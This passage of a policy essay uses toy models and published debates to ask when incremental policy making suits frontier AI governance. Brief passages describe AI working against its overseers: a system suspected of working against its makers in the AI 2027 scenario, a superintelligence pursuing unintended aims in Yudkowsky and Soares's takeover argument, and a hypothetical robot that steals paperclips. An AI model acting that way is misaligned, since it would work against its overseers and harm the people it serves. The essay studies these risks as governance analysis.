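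A more interesting defence of small steps is that people can create some of the missing conditions. Later writers applied trial and error to hazardous technology, where an uncorrected error may do serious harm. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* traces this work through Joseph Morone, Edward Woodhouse and David Collingridge. Collingridge stressed flexibility as well as learning from small steps, and attributed several costly technical failures to the lack of them. An organisation can choose a form of the technology that it can still alter, limit the harm of early mistakes and look for problems before they become obvious, instead of waiting to see whether the situation allows for error.

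Genetic engineering is an example of this going well. In the mid-1970s biologists could transfer genes between species but did not know whether an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. In 1976 the United States National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that required sealed laboratories for the riskier experiments and, for many of them, bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers then tested whether the feared hazards were real. When the tests and growing experience from ordinary research revealed no special danger, the institutes relaxed the rules, starting at the end of 1978. The early restrictions made errors tolerable, and the tests produced feedback that might otherwise have come only from an accident.

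The biologists had to identify the danger before they could contain it or test for it, so they needed the kind of partial theory that Goodin and Waldner had said trial and error requires. Their laboratories also depended mostly on public grants, which gave the institutes a way to enforce the rules. Collingridge's failed projects are weaker evidence for flexibility than they first appear. They show that inflexibility can do harm, but to show that flexibility would have saved them, one also needs to know how flexible projects fared, including those that were abandoned early and forgotten.

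Organisations can improve feedback and tolerance for error by building monitoring systems, running trials and containing a technology. They have much less control over two other conditions, how fast the world changes around them and the smallest scale at which a policy does any good. Becoming more skilful at incrementalism, as Weiss and Woodhouse wanted, will therefore help more with poor feedback and low tolerance for error than with rapid change or policies that work only at a large scale.

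Small steps can also become harder to reverse as they accumulate. Dahl and Lindblom listed reversibility among the advantages of incremental change in 1953, but *Assessing incrementalism* notes that theories of path dependency challenge this assumption by describing how early choices make it harder to change course later. A state pension that pays today's retired people out of today's contributions is easy to start. After thirty years, millions of workers have paid in and expect to be paid in turn. If the government then switches to individual savings accounts, one generation has to fund both its own retirement and its parents'. No single year's decision creates this problem, and each year a small extension costs less than switching.

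The conditions can therefore change while officials keep using the same method, but the older debate mostly treated them as fixed. Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2022), in *On democratic intelligence and failure*, fault the debate for lacking a dynamic view of how politics itself is transformed, and point to political fragmentation and the accumulation of policies. Policies accumulate because governments add measures more readily than they repeal them, and this makes feedback harder to interpret. Ten rules on a subject form 45 pairs that might interact, and forty rules form 780. An official who sees an improvement after adding a forty-first rule will find it much harder to say which rule produced it than one who has just added an eleventh.

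## What models and experiments show about the conditions

Counting the pairs of rules that might interact does not show how much harder the next decision becomes. Formal models, such as Bendor's 1995 model, suit such questions because they make each assumption explicit, so a reader can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds. Other researchers have since simulated searches over thousands of artificial problems or watched volunteers adjust to each other in a laboratory.

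### When repeated small steps help

According to Clausen's *Jonathan Bendor* (2015), Bendor still considers the three main parts of Lindblom's strategy vital. The following simple arithmetic example, which is not Bendor's 1995 model, illustrates what each part depends on.

Suppose an official tries one small change at a time. Half of the possible changes improve policy by 1 point and half worsen it by 1 point. After each trial the official keeps the change if it seems to have helped and otherwise reverses it at no cost. If the official judges correctly with probability c, the expected gain per trial is

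½ × c − ½ × (1 − c) = c − ½

Repeated trials help only officials who judge the results better than chance. An official who is right 60 percent of the time gains about 10 points over a hundred trials, without ranking any values or surveying all the options. One who is right half the time gains nothing, however many trials there are. If delayed harms make bad changes look good, so that the official is right only 40 percent of the time, the official loses 10 points over a hundred trials.

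The benefit of pooling several people's judgments also depends on how accurate and independent those judgments are. If three officials who are each right 60 percent of the time judge independently and follow the majority, they are right about 65 percent of the time, and the gain per trial grows by almost half. But if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 35 percent of the time. If all three rely on the same report, their agreement adds nothing. Clausen reports that Bendor advises having people work independently and choosing them from varied backgrounds.

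The case for searching near present policy is less clear. Suppose an official is considering either one large step, worth 2 points either way, or two small steps worth 1 point each. Each step is equally likely to help or harm, and the official takes only those judged helpful. If the official judges the large step correctly 70 percent of the time, it gains 0.4 points on average. Two small steps judged with 60 percent accuracy gain only 0.2 points together, but with 75 percent accuracy they gain 0.5. Small steps therefore gain more only if officials judge them sufficiently more accurately. Bendor expects them to, because people make many errors when they evaluate something radically different from the status quo. But small effects are harder to distinguish from statistical noise. Familiarity helps most with predicting a step's effects beforehand, while size helps with measuring them afterwards,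 so the better choice will vary by problem.

Conditions are favourable in Bendor's hypothetical example of a hospital whose patients miss appointments. A team that includes a statistician, a doctor and later a receptionist discovers that reminders work better 24 hours ahead than 72. It can learn this within weeks, and a badly timed reminder does little harm. The team also finds that some patients lack childcare, which changing the timing of reminders won't fix, so the hospital opens a crèche.

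In 2015, Bendor found that evidence had grown stronger for Lindblom's view of how conflicting preferences affect policy making. He also rejected Lindblom's dichotomy between disjointed incrementalism and the synoptic method, telling Clausen that "there aren't just two fixed methods of decision making." His toolkit adds dividing a problem into parts, imitating organisations that have already dealt with it, and recombining ideas from different fields. This loosens the typology's link between each quadrant and a single method, but the tools have conditions of their own. For example, a country cannot use imitation if it is the first to face a problem.

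### Smooth and rugged landscapes

In the example above, the value of each change didn't depend on which others were in place, but with real measures it often does. Suppose a city rates its transport at 50 points. Running more buses alone would lower the score to 45 because they would sit in traffic, and creating bus lanes alone would lower it to 40 because the lanes would be nearly empty. Doing both would raise it to 80. An official who considers one measure at a time and accepts only improvements will adopt neither.

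The NK model extends this problem to many measures. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised it in the late 1980s to study evolution, and management researchers later borrowed it. Applied to policy, the model treats a policy as N measures, each either on or off. Each measure's contribution depends on its own state and the states of K others. A computer draws these contributions at random, and the policy's value is their average.

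K formally measures one kind of continuity, the similarity between a policy and its neighbours. With N = 100 and K = 2, switching one element changes three contributions on average, and an official can ignore the other 97, as with the synoptic sum W(x). With K = 99, switching one element changes all 100 contributions, so experience with the present policy doesn't help predict how even its nearest neighbours would perform.

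Researchers picture each policy as a place on a map and its value as the height of the ground. When K is 0, the landscape is smooth and has one peak. *Models of Extinction*, a review of work on how species die out, explains that a search can reach this peak from anywhere by changing one element at a time and accepting only improvements. At the other extreme, every policy's value is independent of every other's. With twenty elements, a policy then has a 1 in 21 chance of being better than all twenty policies that differ from it in one element, which makes it a local peak. About 50,000 of the roughly one million possible policies are local peaks, and a search that accepts only improvements stops at the first one it reaches.

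In *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, Chen and Tang (2025) proved that as N grows, with K a fixed fraction of it, the value of the best policy does not depend on that fraction. Interdependence therefore does not lower what is achievable in these landscapes, but it does separate the good policies from one another. Exponentially many policies are close to the best, and they typically differ from one another in about half of their elements. Near the very top, moving from one to another without falling to a lower level requires at least one step that changes about half of all the elements.

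Policies can be scored so that the average is 0 and the best is 100. When K is half of N and the landscape is large enough, their formula implies that changing any one element of a policy that scores above about 88 will almost certainly take it below 88. Officials who have found such a policy can't improve it by adjusting one thing at a time, and may conclude that nothing better exists.

The theorem does limited damage to Lindblom's case, since it concerns movement among excellent policies and he never promised the best one. It does not rule out improving a poor policy step by step. Chen and Tang also proved that when interdependence is low enough, a path that stays above a given lower level very probably exists. The theorem does weaken Lindblom's hope that many small steps can add up to a transformation. In a rugged landscape, they may do so only if people accept worse policies along the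 way.

Requiring every step to be an improvement is more restrictive still. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) showed that, for a large class of interaction patterns, the chance that a landscape can be crossed by improving steps alone shrinks exponentially as elements are added. The paper also notes that measured biological landscapes are less rugged than the fully random extreme. Policy landscapes probably are too, because most measures interact with some others and few interact with all of them. However, nobody has a reliable estimate of K for a real set of policies such as a tax code.

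Simulations suggest one way out of the local peaks. Chanda and Yayavaram (2020), in *An Algorithm to find Superior Fitness on NK Landscapes under High Complexity*, named their search method "muddling through" after Lindblom's. They divided a policy's twenty elements among four groups, which can be thought of as departments. A department accepts a change if it raises the total contribution of its own elements, even when the whole policy gets worse. The search records the best whole policy it has visited. Across 10,000 landscapes, this method beat ordinary hill-climbing when each element depended on eight or more others. It did worse when each depended on three or fewer, because judging changes by department closed off some paths to the few high peaks.

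Chanda and Yayavaram (2021), in *Overcoming Complexity Catastrophe*, measured how much interdependence lowers the value that a search reaches. Between K = 3 and K = 19, this value fell by about 8 percent for hill-climbing and about 1 percent for the departments. A random policy already scores about half of the maximum, so the 8 percent drop is more than 8 percent of what searching adds. The departments' final policies were also further from where they had started.

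These results support Lindblom's view that partial and even selfish judgements can serve the whole, but they depend on two features that his account lacked. First, something has to score the whole policy and record the best version, which in a government would be a job for a central office. Second, the search can try bad policies without consequences. Chanda and Yayavaram compare these trials to reconnaissance missions, but a government that tries a bad policy usually imposes it on people.

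Designers face the same problem under easier conditions. *Dealing with complexity* (2015), a simulation study, found that widening a search in stages can work better than searching everything at once. It gives the example of Team New Zealand's yacht for the America's Cup, whose hull, keel, mast and sails all affected one another. The team began with the hull, trying only simple variations of the keel, and broadened the search later. It could accept some poor intermediate designs because it didn't have to race them.

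### Players who adjust to each other

Simulated searchers follow their programmed rules, so they cannot show whether people would proceed by small steps. Knott and colleagues studied human players in a game based on a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms choose how much of the same product to make and the price falls as their total output rises. They chose this game partly because it resembles an example of incremental decisions that Lindblom gave in 1965. The players' only information about each other's choices was the history of their own interaction.

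A made-up market with two firms shows how mutual adjustment can work. The price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. A firm whose rival makes q units earns most by making (12 − q)/2. If each firm makes 4 units, neither can gain by changing alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both firms start at 2 units and each expects the other to repeat its last choice. They move to 5, then 3.5, then 4.25, and the distance from 4 halves each round. The firms approach the equilibrium even though each wrongly predicts the other's output in every round.

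Knott and colleagues varied two things that can make such a setting complex: the risk of a bad decision and the uncertainty about where a course of action would lead. *Revisiting Rational Incremental Decision*, Lee and Walker's plan for repeating the experiment in Asia, describes the four resulting versions of the game, which combine high or low risk with high or low uncertainty. It also lists the patterns of play that the original researchers expected. Players might respond to the rival's last move, as the two firms above do, update probabilities by Bayes' rule, adjust gradually to each other, or stop at any result that satisfied them. Small moves alone do not show which pattern a player is following, because someone who changes output a little each round could be muddling through or updating by Bayes' rule with little data.

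In *Insights from experiments with duopoly games* (2017), Lee, Moon and Kim repeated the experiment in Hong Kong and Korea. Players who made incremental decisions in the earlier rounds reached more rational results and earned more. Lee and Moon also found that uncertainty and an incremental start in the first five rounds had significant effects in both sets of data.

This is modest support for small steps. The experiment varied uncertainty and risk but let players choose how to begin, so those who started gradually may just have been better at the game. Players could also see their partner's past play after every round, and a bad choice cost them a few dollars at most, conditions in which few critics of incrementalism would expect it to fail.

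The game also did not include outsiders. In the made-up market, if the firms adjusted further and cut output to 3 units each, each would earn 18 instead of 16, but buyers would pay 6 per unit instead of 4. Lindblom's mutual adjustment has the same weakness when the people it harms take no part in it.

### Taking away one condition at a time

In the duopoly game, feedback was quick, losses were small, and a mistake in one round did not stop anyone from playing the next. Simple calculations can show what changes when one condition fails, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of any real risk.

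Take first continuity, which a hidden threshold breaks. Each safe step gains 1 point, and the step that crosses the threshold loses 10. The official knows that the threshold lies at one of twenty steps, each equally likely, and gets no warning before crossing it. After k safe steps there are 20 − k places left, so the next step crosses with probability p = 1/(20 − k). Its expected gain is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

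This reaches zero when p is 1/11, after nine safe steps. The tenth step breaks even and every later step loses on average, even though every result so far has been good.

Suppose instead that there is no threshold and each step carries the same unknown chance of losing 10. By Laplace's rule of succession, an official who starts by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely should put the risk of the next step at 1/(k + 2) after k safe steps. The advice is the opposite of that in the threshold case, although the stakes and the record are the same.

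| Safe steps so far | Expected gain from the next step, with a hidden threshold | Expected gain from the next step, with a constant unknown risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.45 | −4.50 |
| 5 | +0.27 | −0.57 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | −1.20 | +0.35 |
| 19 | −10.00 | +0.48 |

After nine safe steps, an official who believes in the threshold should stop, while one who believes in a constant risk should become willing to start. The second official would need to have watched someone else take those nine steps, because the early ones look like bad bets. As Goodin and Waldner argued, a good record is therefore reassuring only given some theory of how the harm comes about.

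The case for stopping also weakens quickly if the threshold may not exist, because each safe step is then some evidence that there isn't one. With these numbers, an official who is initially less than two-thirds sure there is a threshold should take all twenty steps. People who agree about the stakes and the record can disagree about whether to take the next step because one is 60 percent sure there is a threshold and the other is 90 percent sure.

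*From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty* (Heino, Proverbio and colleagues, 2024) describes the same danger in protective systems such as dams and hospitals, which can absorb growing stress without visible change and then give way. It suggests adding layers of protection that fail gradually, which leaves time for repairs. In the calculation, this would mean a loss smaller than 10 or a warning before the threshold. With a loss of only 3 points, the next step would remain worth taking until sixteen safe steps had passed.

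The second calculation isolates feedback. If a quantity doubles every T months and information about its effects takes L months to arrive, then before anyone can correct it, it grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

With T = 6 and L = 24, the factor is 16. The calculation assumes steady doubling, no useful early signs and an immediate response once the information arrives. If the response takes another six months, the factor becomes 32. The six-month doubling time is arbitrary, not a measurement of AI progress.

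Delay matters much more when growth is exponential. A quantity that doubles every six months is 16 times as large after two years, while one that adds its starting amount every six months is only five times as large. Halving the delay to twelve months cuts the factor of 16 to 4, and so does slowing the doubling to once a year. Officials can therefore monitor faster or slow the growth, whichever is more practical. Taking smaller steps more often helps only if it slows the total growth or brings the information sooner. These factors measure only relative growth, so a sixteenfold increase in something harmless may still be harmless.

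The third calculation removes tolerance for error. If each of a hundred steps carries an independent 1 percent risk of irreparable disaster, the chance of surviving all of them is about 37 percent (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Even instant, perfect feedback does not help, because it arrives after the irreversible mistake. The calculation assumes that the risk stays at 1 percent, but officials who learn from near misses might reduce it.

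Averages can hide this kind of risk. Suppose each safe step makes a country 5 percent richer and ruin leaves it with nothing. After 100 steps, a surviving country is about 131 times as rich as at the start, and the average across all countries, including the ruined ones, is about 48 times the starting wealth. An official who maximised this average would take every step, but nearly two-thirds of the countries that did so would be ruined. Heino and colleagues therefore argue that avoiding losses, which psychologists have often seen as a bias, can be sensible, because gains are worth little to someone who may not survive to use them.

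Splitting each step into ten equal steps leaves the total risk about the same if a step one-tenth as large carries one-tenth of the risk. If risk is instead proportional to the square of the step's size, each small step carries one-hundredth of the original step's risk, and the ten together carry about one-tenth of it.

A country that wanted a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 steps would need to keep the risk of each step to about one in a thousand. Experience alone could hardly confirm that the risk was that low. Fifty safe steps in a row would be weak evidence of a risk below 1 percent, since they have a 61 percent chance of happening even at 1 percent. The country would need about 3,000 trouble-free cases, as a drug trial would to rule out an equally rare side effect. It would have to rely mostly on other evidence, such as tests in which failure is survivable or an understanding of what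 could cause the disaster.

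## Rival answers to where frontier AI governance belongs

Writers on frontier AI disagree about how harm comes about. They therefore disagree about whether a record of safe steps is a reason to continue or to stop, and about what kind of decision governments face. Hardly any of them use Braybrooke and Lindblom's typology, so placing them in it means inferring from their views on how fast things will change, how well anyone understands the change, and how far governments should depart from present policy.

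### Normal technology and small steps

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case that fits incremental politics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that a new AI method changes little until a company builds a product from it, people learn to use the product and organisations rearrange their work, and that each stage can only happen so fast. Electricity hardly raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, jobs and training around production lines.

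Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of road testing could be only somewhat larger than the last.

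If this is right, the conditions for small steps mostly hold. Effects arrive gradually, so experience remains useful. Feedback comes early, because organisations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that steals when sent to fetch paperclips quickly, and its owners would shut it down long before they gave it a factory to run. Financial controls and safety regulation would limit the damage from mistakes that weren't caught early.

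They recommend a policy of resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. It includes early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and several regulators instead of one. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because one leaked model or cheaper training method could defeat it.

Much of this resembles Lindblom's reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to choose policies by multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the harm it would cause, because they see no set of similar past events or precise model from which to estimate that probability. Lindblom objected to the synoptic sum W(x) on similar grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor also look for policies that people with different values can accept, just as Lindblom's legislators supported the same tax for different reasons.

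*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) applies Lindblom's idea of muddling through directly to AI policy, to explain how governments correct AI rules in stages. It examines whether officials have changed their response or only restated their commitments, and whether decision-makers have a way to learn of the consequences. The study draws on interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council and an analysis of 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina's agencies had binding duties to keep track of the AI they used, but the provisions for challenging and correcting an AI-influenced decision were only advisory. The study concerns AI in places such as benefits offices, not frontier models, but Lindblom's method has the same weakness, because small steps correct a harm only if decision-makers hear from the people it affects.

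The case for gradual change is weaker for deliberate misuse. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse relies instead on defenders keeping up, as they eventually did with computer worms. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their restatement, says that a reader can consistently accept the economic argument without the safety argument, or the reverse. The incremental placement is therefore better supported for AI's effects on office work than for its use in cyberattacks.

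*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This objection has the same form as the hidden-threshold problem. Although the reply disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the situation, it suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing one's own defences is especially dangerous if AI is abnormal.

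Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position with their own two-by-two chart. Its axes are how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. The authors place themselves high on both. The "missing quadrant" does not correspond to any of Braybrooke and Lindblom's four decision situations, because the chart sorts opinions about AI rather than decisions.

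Kapoor and colleagues also call for "dramatic institutional change", which seems to go beyond small steps. Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. A government could replace its drug agency or approve one new kind of computer simulation at a time. Only the second is incremental, although Lindblom would add that enough such approvals might amount to dramatic change. Their view that bottlenecks slow AI's effects does not determine how large each reform should be.

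### A century in a decade

Other writers expect AI to change the world faster than institutions can follow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI took over much of scientific research and compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. The European Union took about three years to turn its 2021 proposal for an AI Act into law. If progress were ten times faster than in the past, a law that took as long would have to cope with about thirty years' worth of change before it was adopted.

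MacAskill and Moorhouse list challenges that could arrive together, including an AI takeover, new weapons, the concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They also list "unknown unknowns", so their scenario combines large change with low understanding and fits the quadrant of crisis and grand opportunity. The scenario includes opportunity as well as crisis, because they count abundance among the things a society would have to manage.

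MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of these problems cannot be left to a trustworthy superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), because they arise before one exists, the chance to act closes early, or the first decisions set precedents. A treaty on space resources, for example, is easier to negotiate while no country knows whether it will be the one that can take them. Preparation partly substitutes for the method that the crisis quadrant lacks, and much of it can be done in modest, early steps.

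Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in *AI 2027* about how such a period might unfold. They predicted that over the next decade superhuman AI would have more impact than the Industrial Revolution. The story's turning point fits the crisis quadrant unusually well. A small committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to keep using a powerful system that researchers suspect of working against them, when the evidence is ambiguous and a Chinese rival is close behind.

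Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Detail lowers the chance that a whole story comes true. If a scenario has ten independent details that are each 80 percent likely, all ten occur only about 11 percent of the time. A missed date is therefore weak evidence against the broader claim, though critics often treat the dates as a forecast that events will confirm or refute. However, a claim that no missed date could count against would be of little use to a government deciding when to act.

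The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently moved towards this view. Early in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. After three months inside the AI company Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in speed within a year, probably mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

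The progress of AI in mathematics also persuaded Patel. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel grants that AI still shows little ability to pose deep questions or open new fields. But Patel argues that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want understanding and an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works. A persistent system that combines known ideas and tests the results could find many such recipes.

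Kapoor and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from a similar contrast, the widening gap they see between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Both findings can be correct, because the two sides disagree about how much of AI research consists of checkable problems. If most of it does consist of such problems, a system that writes poor research papers could still improve its successor quickly.

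Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect the rest of society to change at the same speed, because a better-designed system cannot make hospitals reorganise or volunteers complete a drug trial sooner. Patel accepts part of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which answers a reader who saw no such revolution in their daily work with AI. Patel replies that current models lack some of the ability to learn on the job, and that anyone who thinks these models can already automate all office work is wrong. Slow change in an ordinary office in 2026 is therefore compatible with both positions.

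The crisis placement also doesn't require certainty that rapid change is coming. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Both agreed that society needs a plan, because even a one-in-five chance is too large to ignore. The two estimates could still justify different measures, especially if one is costly and cannot wait.

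### A halt based on one prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the world already knows enough to refuse the next step toward superintelligence. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that companies grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue once it has far more power. Humans evolved a taste for energy-rich food but went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy in them. A superintelligence could likewise end up with aims its makers never intended, and people would be an obstacle to those aims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could learn from the first serious failure because it would kill everyone.

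Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops the development of more capable AI. It would require monitoring of powerful computing hardware, with a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and governments would have to be ready to use force to uphold it.

We can attribute high understanding even to people who stress how little anyone understands about AI, because their claim to knowledge is narrow. They compare it to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which doesn't require knowing where each molecule will go. In terms of the sum W(x), they claim that one item in the column for superintelligence is so bad that the other items no longer matter.

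Yudkowsky and Soares forecast an outcome to avoid but do not describe an ideal society. Their forecast is far less than the complete and correct blueprint that Braybrooke and Lindblom associated with revolutionary and utopian decisions. One could even call the halt they propose a decision to avoid a large change, since its purpose is to keep the world from acquiring a new and more powerful kind of agent.

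Whether that description fits depends on the baseline. A halt would keep AI capabilities where they are, but it would be an enormous change in law, because no treaty has ever restricted general-purpose computing worldwide. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, governments likewise changed an industry to keep the atmosphere as it was. But they first agreed to cut the main chemicals by about half, then moved to phasing them out as evidence and substitutes improved. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that half a halt is like 70 percent of a moon landing, because one project that continued in secret could be enough to cause the disaster.

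The halt itself therefore belongs on the large-change side of the typology. Even if one accepts the forecast, it probably belongs in the crisis quadrant, because a government can know that a danger is real without knowing how to remove it. Nobody knows how well inspectors could find hidden computing centres, how rival states would respond to a threatened strike or how long the treaty would hold. Placing the halt in the revolutionary quadrant would require good forecasts of the remedy's effects as well as of the danger.

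Most critics do not accept the forecast either. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. Measuring the asteroid posed no danger, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people might learn whether a superintelligence is dangerous only from the disaster itself.

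People who fear rapid progress also disagree about when to stop. The subtitle of the podcast debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil comes from a warning that if we pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake." A halt that only a few experts thought justified would lack the agreement on values that a collective decision needs. Patel adds, in summarising the debate, that countries should stop antagonising China if they may later need its consent to a treaty.

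### Risk measured against limits

Regulators and companies have meanwhile been turning parts of the problem into something that looks more like administration. In July 2025, independent experts working for the European Commission finished a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models identify severe risks such as help with biological weapons, set levels of risk they will not accept, test their models against those levels and add safeguards where necessary. Company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have a similar structure and tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Technical standards supply common procedures for managing and documenting this work.

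Civil aviation shows how well such methods can work. Designers of large airliners aim to keep failures that would destroy the aircraft to less than about one in a billion flight hours. They can work towards this limit because they have long records of how parts fail and can calculate what happens when two fail together. They can test a valve without first settling how much society values travel. If AI developers could estimate the chance of a severe failure in the same way, much of frontier AI governance would be technical administration.

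At present they can measure some quantities very well without knowing how those quantities relate to danger. The AI Act, as the European Union adopted it in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the training of a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens uses about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line. An official can check this. But suppose developers learn each year to get the same abilities from a third of the computation. Two years later, an equally dangerous model needs only a ninth as much and falls well below the line. The count would still be accurate, though it would no longer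 pick out the same danger.

Tests of what a model can do measure danger more directly, but they leave much of its effect on society unmeasured. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, reports an analysis of about a hundred AI safety evaluations that found no single one could reliably show a system's impact on society. For example, a test can measure how often a chatbot states falsehoods without showing whether a misinformation campaign has changed what people believe. Fourie argues that regulating AI is too complex, ambiguous and disputed for technical methods alone, and proposes structured public deliberation in which officials consider benefits as well as risks.

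This criticism concerns understanding in its wider sense, since somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a tester can compare results with a limit. A company that sets the limit for its own product also decides how much risk is acceptable for people who will never use it. A defender of the code can reply that limits make the choice visible, and that a published number is easier to argue about than an executive's private judgement.

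The code and the company policies therefore look like technical administration, but without all of the knowledge that would justify classifying them that way. Their provisions for regular review would make little sense if the drafters thought they had found the right limits. They are more accurately described as incremental politics carried out with administrative tools, in which each round of testing may also improve understanding. A precise-looking limit could discourage people from asking whether anyone has measured the right thing.

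### One field, several kinds of decision

All four placements treat frontier AI governance as one decision, but legislatures vote on particular measures. Kapoor and Narayanan separate such measures in their essay on extraordinary intervention, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because its abilities can surprise even its developers, and he infers that governments may have to stop companies from selling dangerous systems.

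Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who did not cause the harm and bypasses the usual democratic process. They rate voluntary pre-release evaluations of models low on this scale. They consider export controls on chips modest, because countries often restrict sensitive exports, and rate licences for model releases and bans on open models much higher. Their scale is the closest in this debate to Braybrooke and Lindblom's axis of change, but it measures departures from liberal and legal norms rather than effects on the world. An export control that changed which country led in AI would have large effects, even though they class such controls as modest.

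Chatbots for children are much easier to place in the typology. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not a person and that they should take a break. If the reminders don't work, legislators can change the interval or try another rule. A review of *AI as Normal Technology* in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on the present harms of AI, such as deepfakes. Someone can therefore share the essay's doubts about superintelligence and still want strict rules for today's products.

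Other measures combine the axes differently:

| Measure | Change from present policy | Knowledge of the effects | Likely placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders in children's chatbots | Small | Partial, but improves within months | Incremental politics |
| Letting companies publish a new model's weights | Small where this is already legal | Good if the model resembles earlier ones, otherwise poor | Incremental politics, or crisis if the new abilities are dangerous |
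| Tighter export controls on chips | Small to moderate | Better for chip sales than for rivals' responses | Incremental politics |
| A global halt to training more capable models | Very large | Poor for enforcement and its side effects | Crisis and grand opportunity |

A small legal step needs separate attention because its effects could be large and permanent. For example, a government may permit the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, by doing nothing. Once people have copied the weights, no later law can make it possible to recover every copy.

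One can also separate AI systems by their abilities. *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes very good language models from hypothetical future systems that would differ from them in kind. On that view, a government could treat the first as incremental politics while preparing for the second as a possible crisis. It would need a way to tell when AI had moved from the first kind to the second, which is difficult if the difference lies in how a system works and not in whether a score passes a threshold.

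The case for splitting the field is persuasive as a description, since these measures do differ on both axes, but it is less useful as advice because the measures affect one another. For example, export controls may keep a country from training a powerful model, but the country can still use one if a company publishes its weights. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some conflicts allow no compromise, such as the one over open models, which spread the means of defence if AI is a normal technology but would make a superintelligence harder to control. Officials who considered each measure on its own would miss these effects, as the river towns did when they raised their flood walls one by one.

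### Change in policy and change in the world

Some of the disagreement about placement disappears once everyone says what is changing and over what period. Unlike people who expect a scenario like *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor think the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025, but they also believe that AI may eventually transform society as deeply as industrialisation did. Nearly everyone in this debate expects large change in the world over fifty years unless someone prevents it, but they disagree sharply about how much will change over three.

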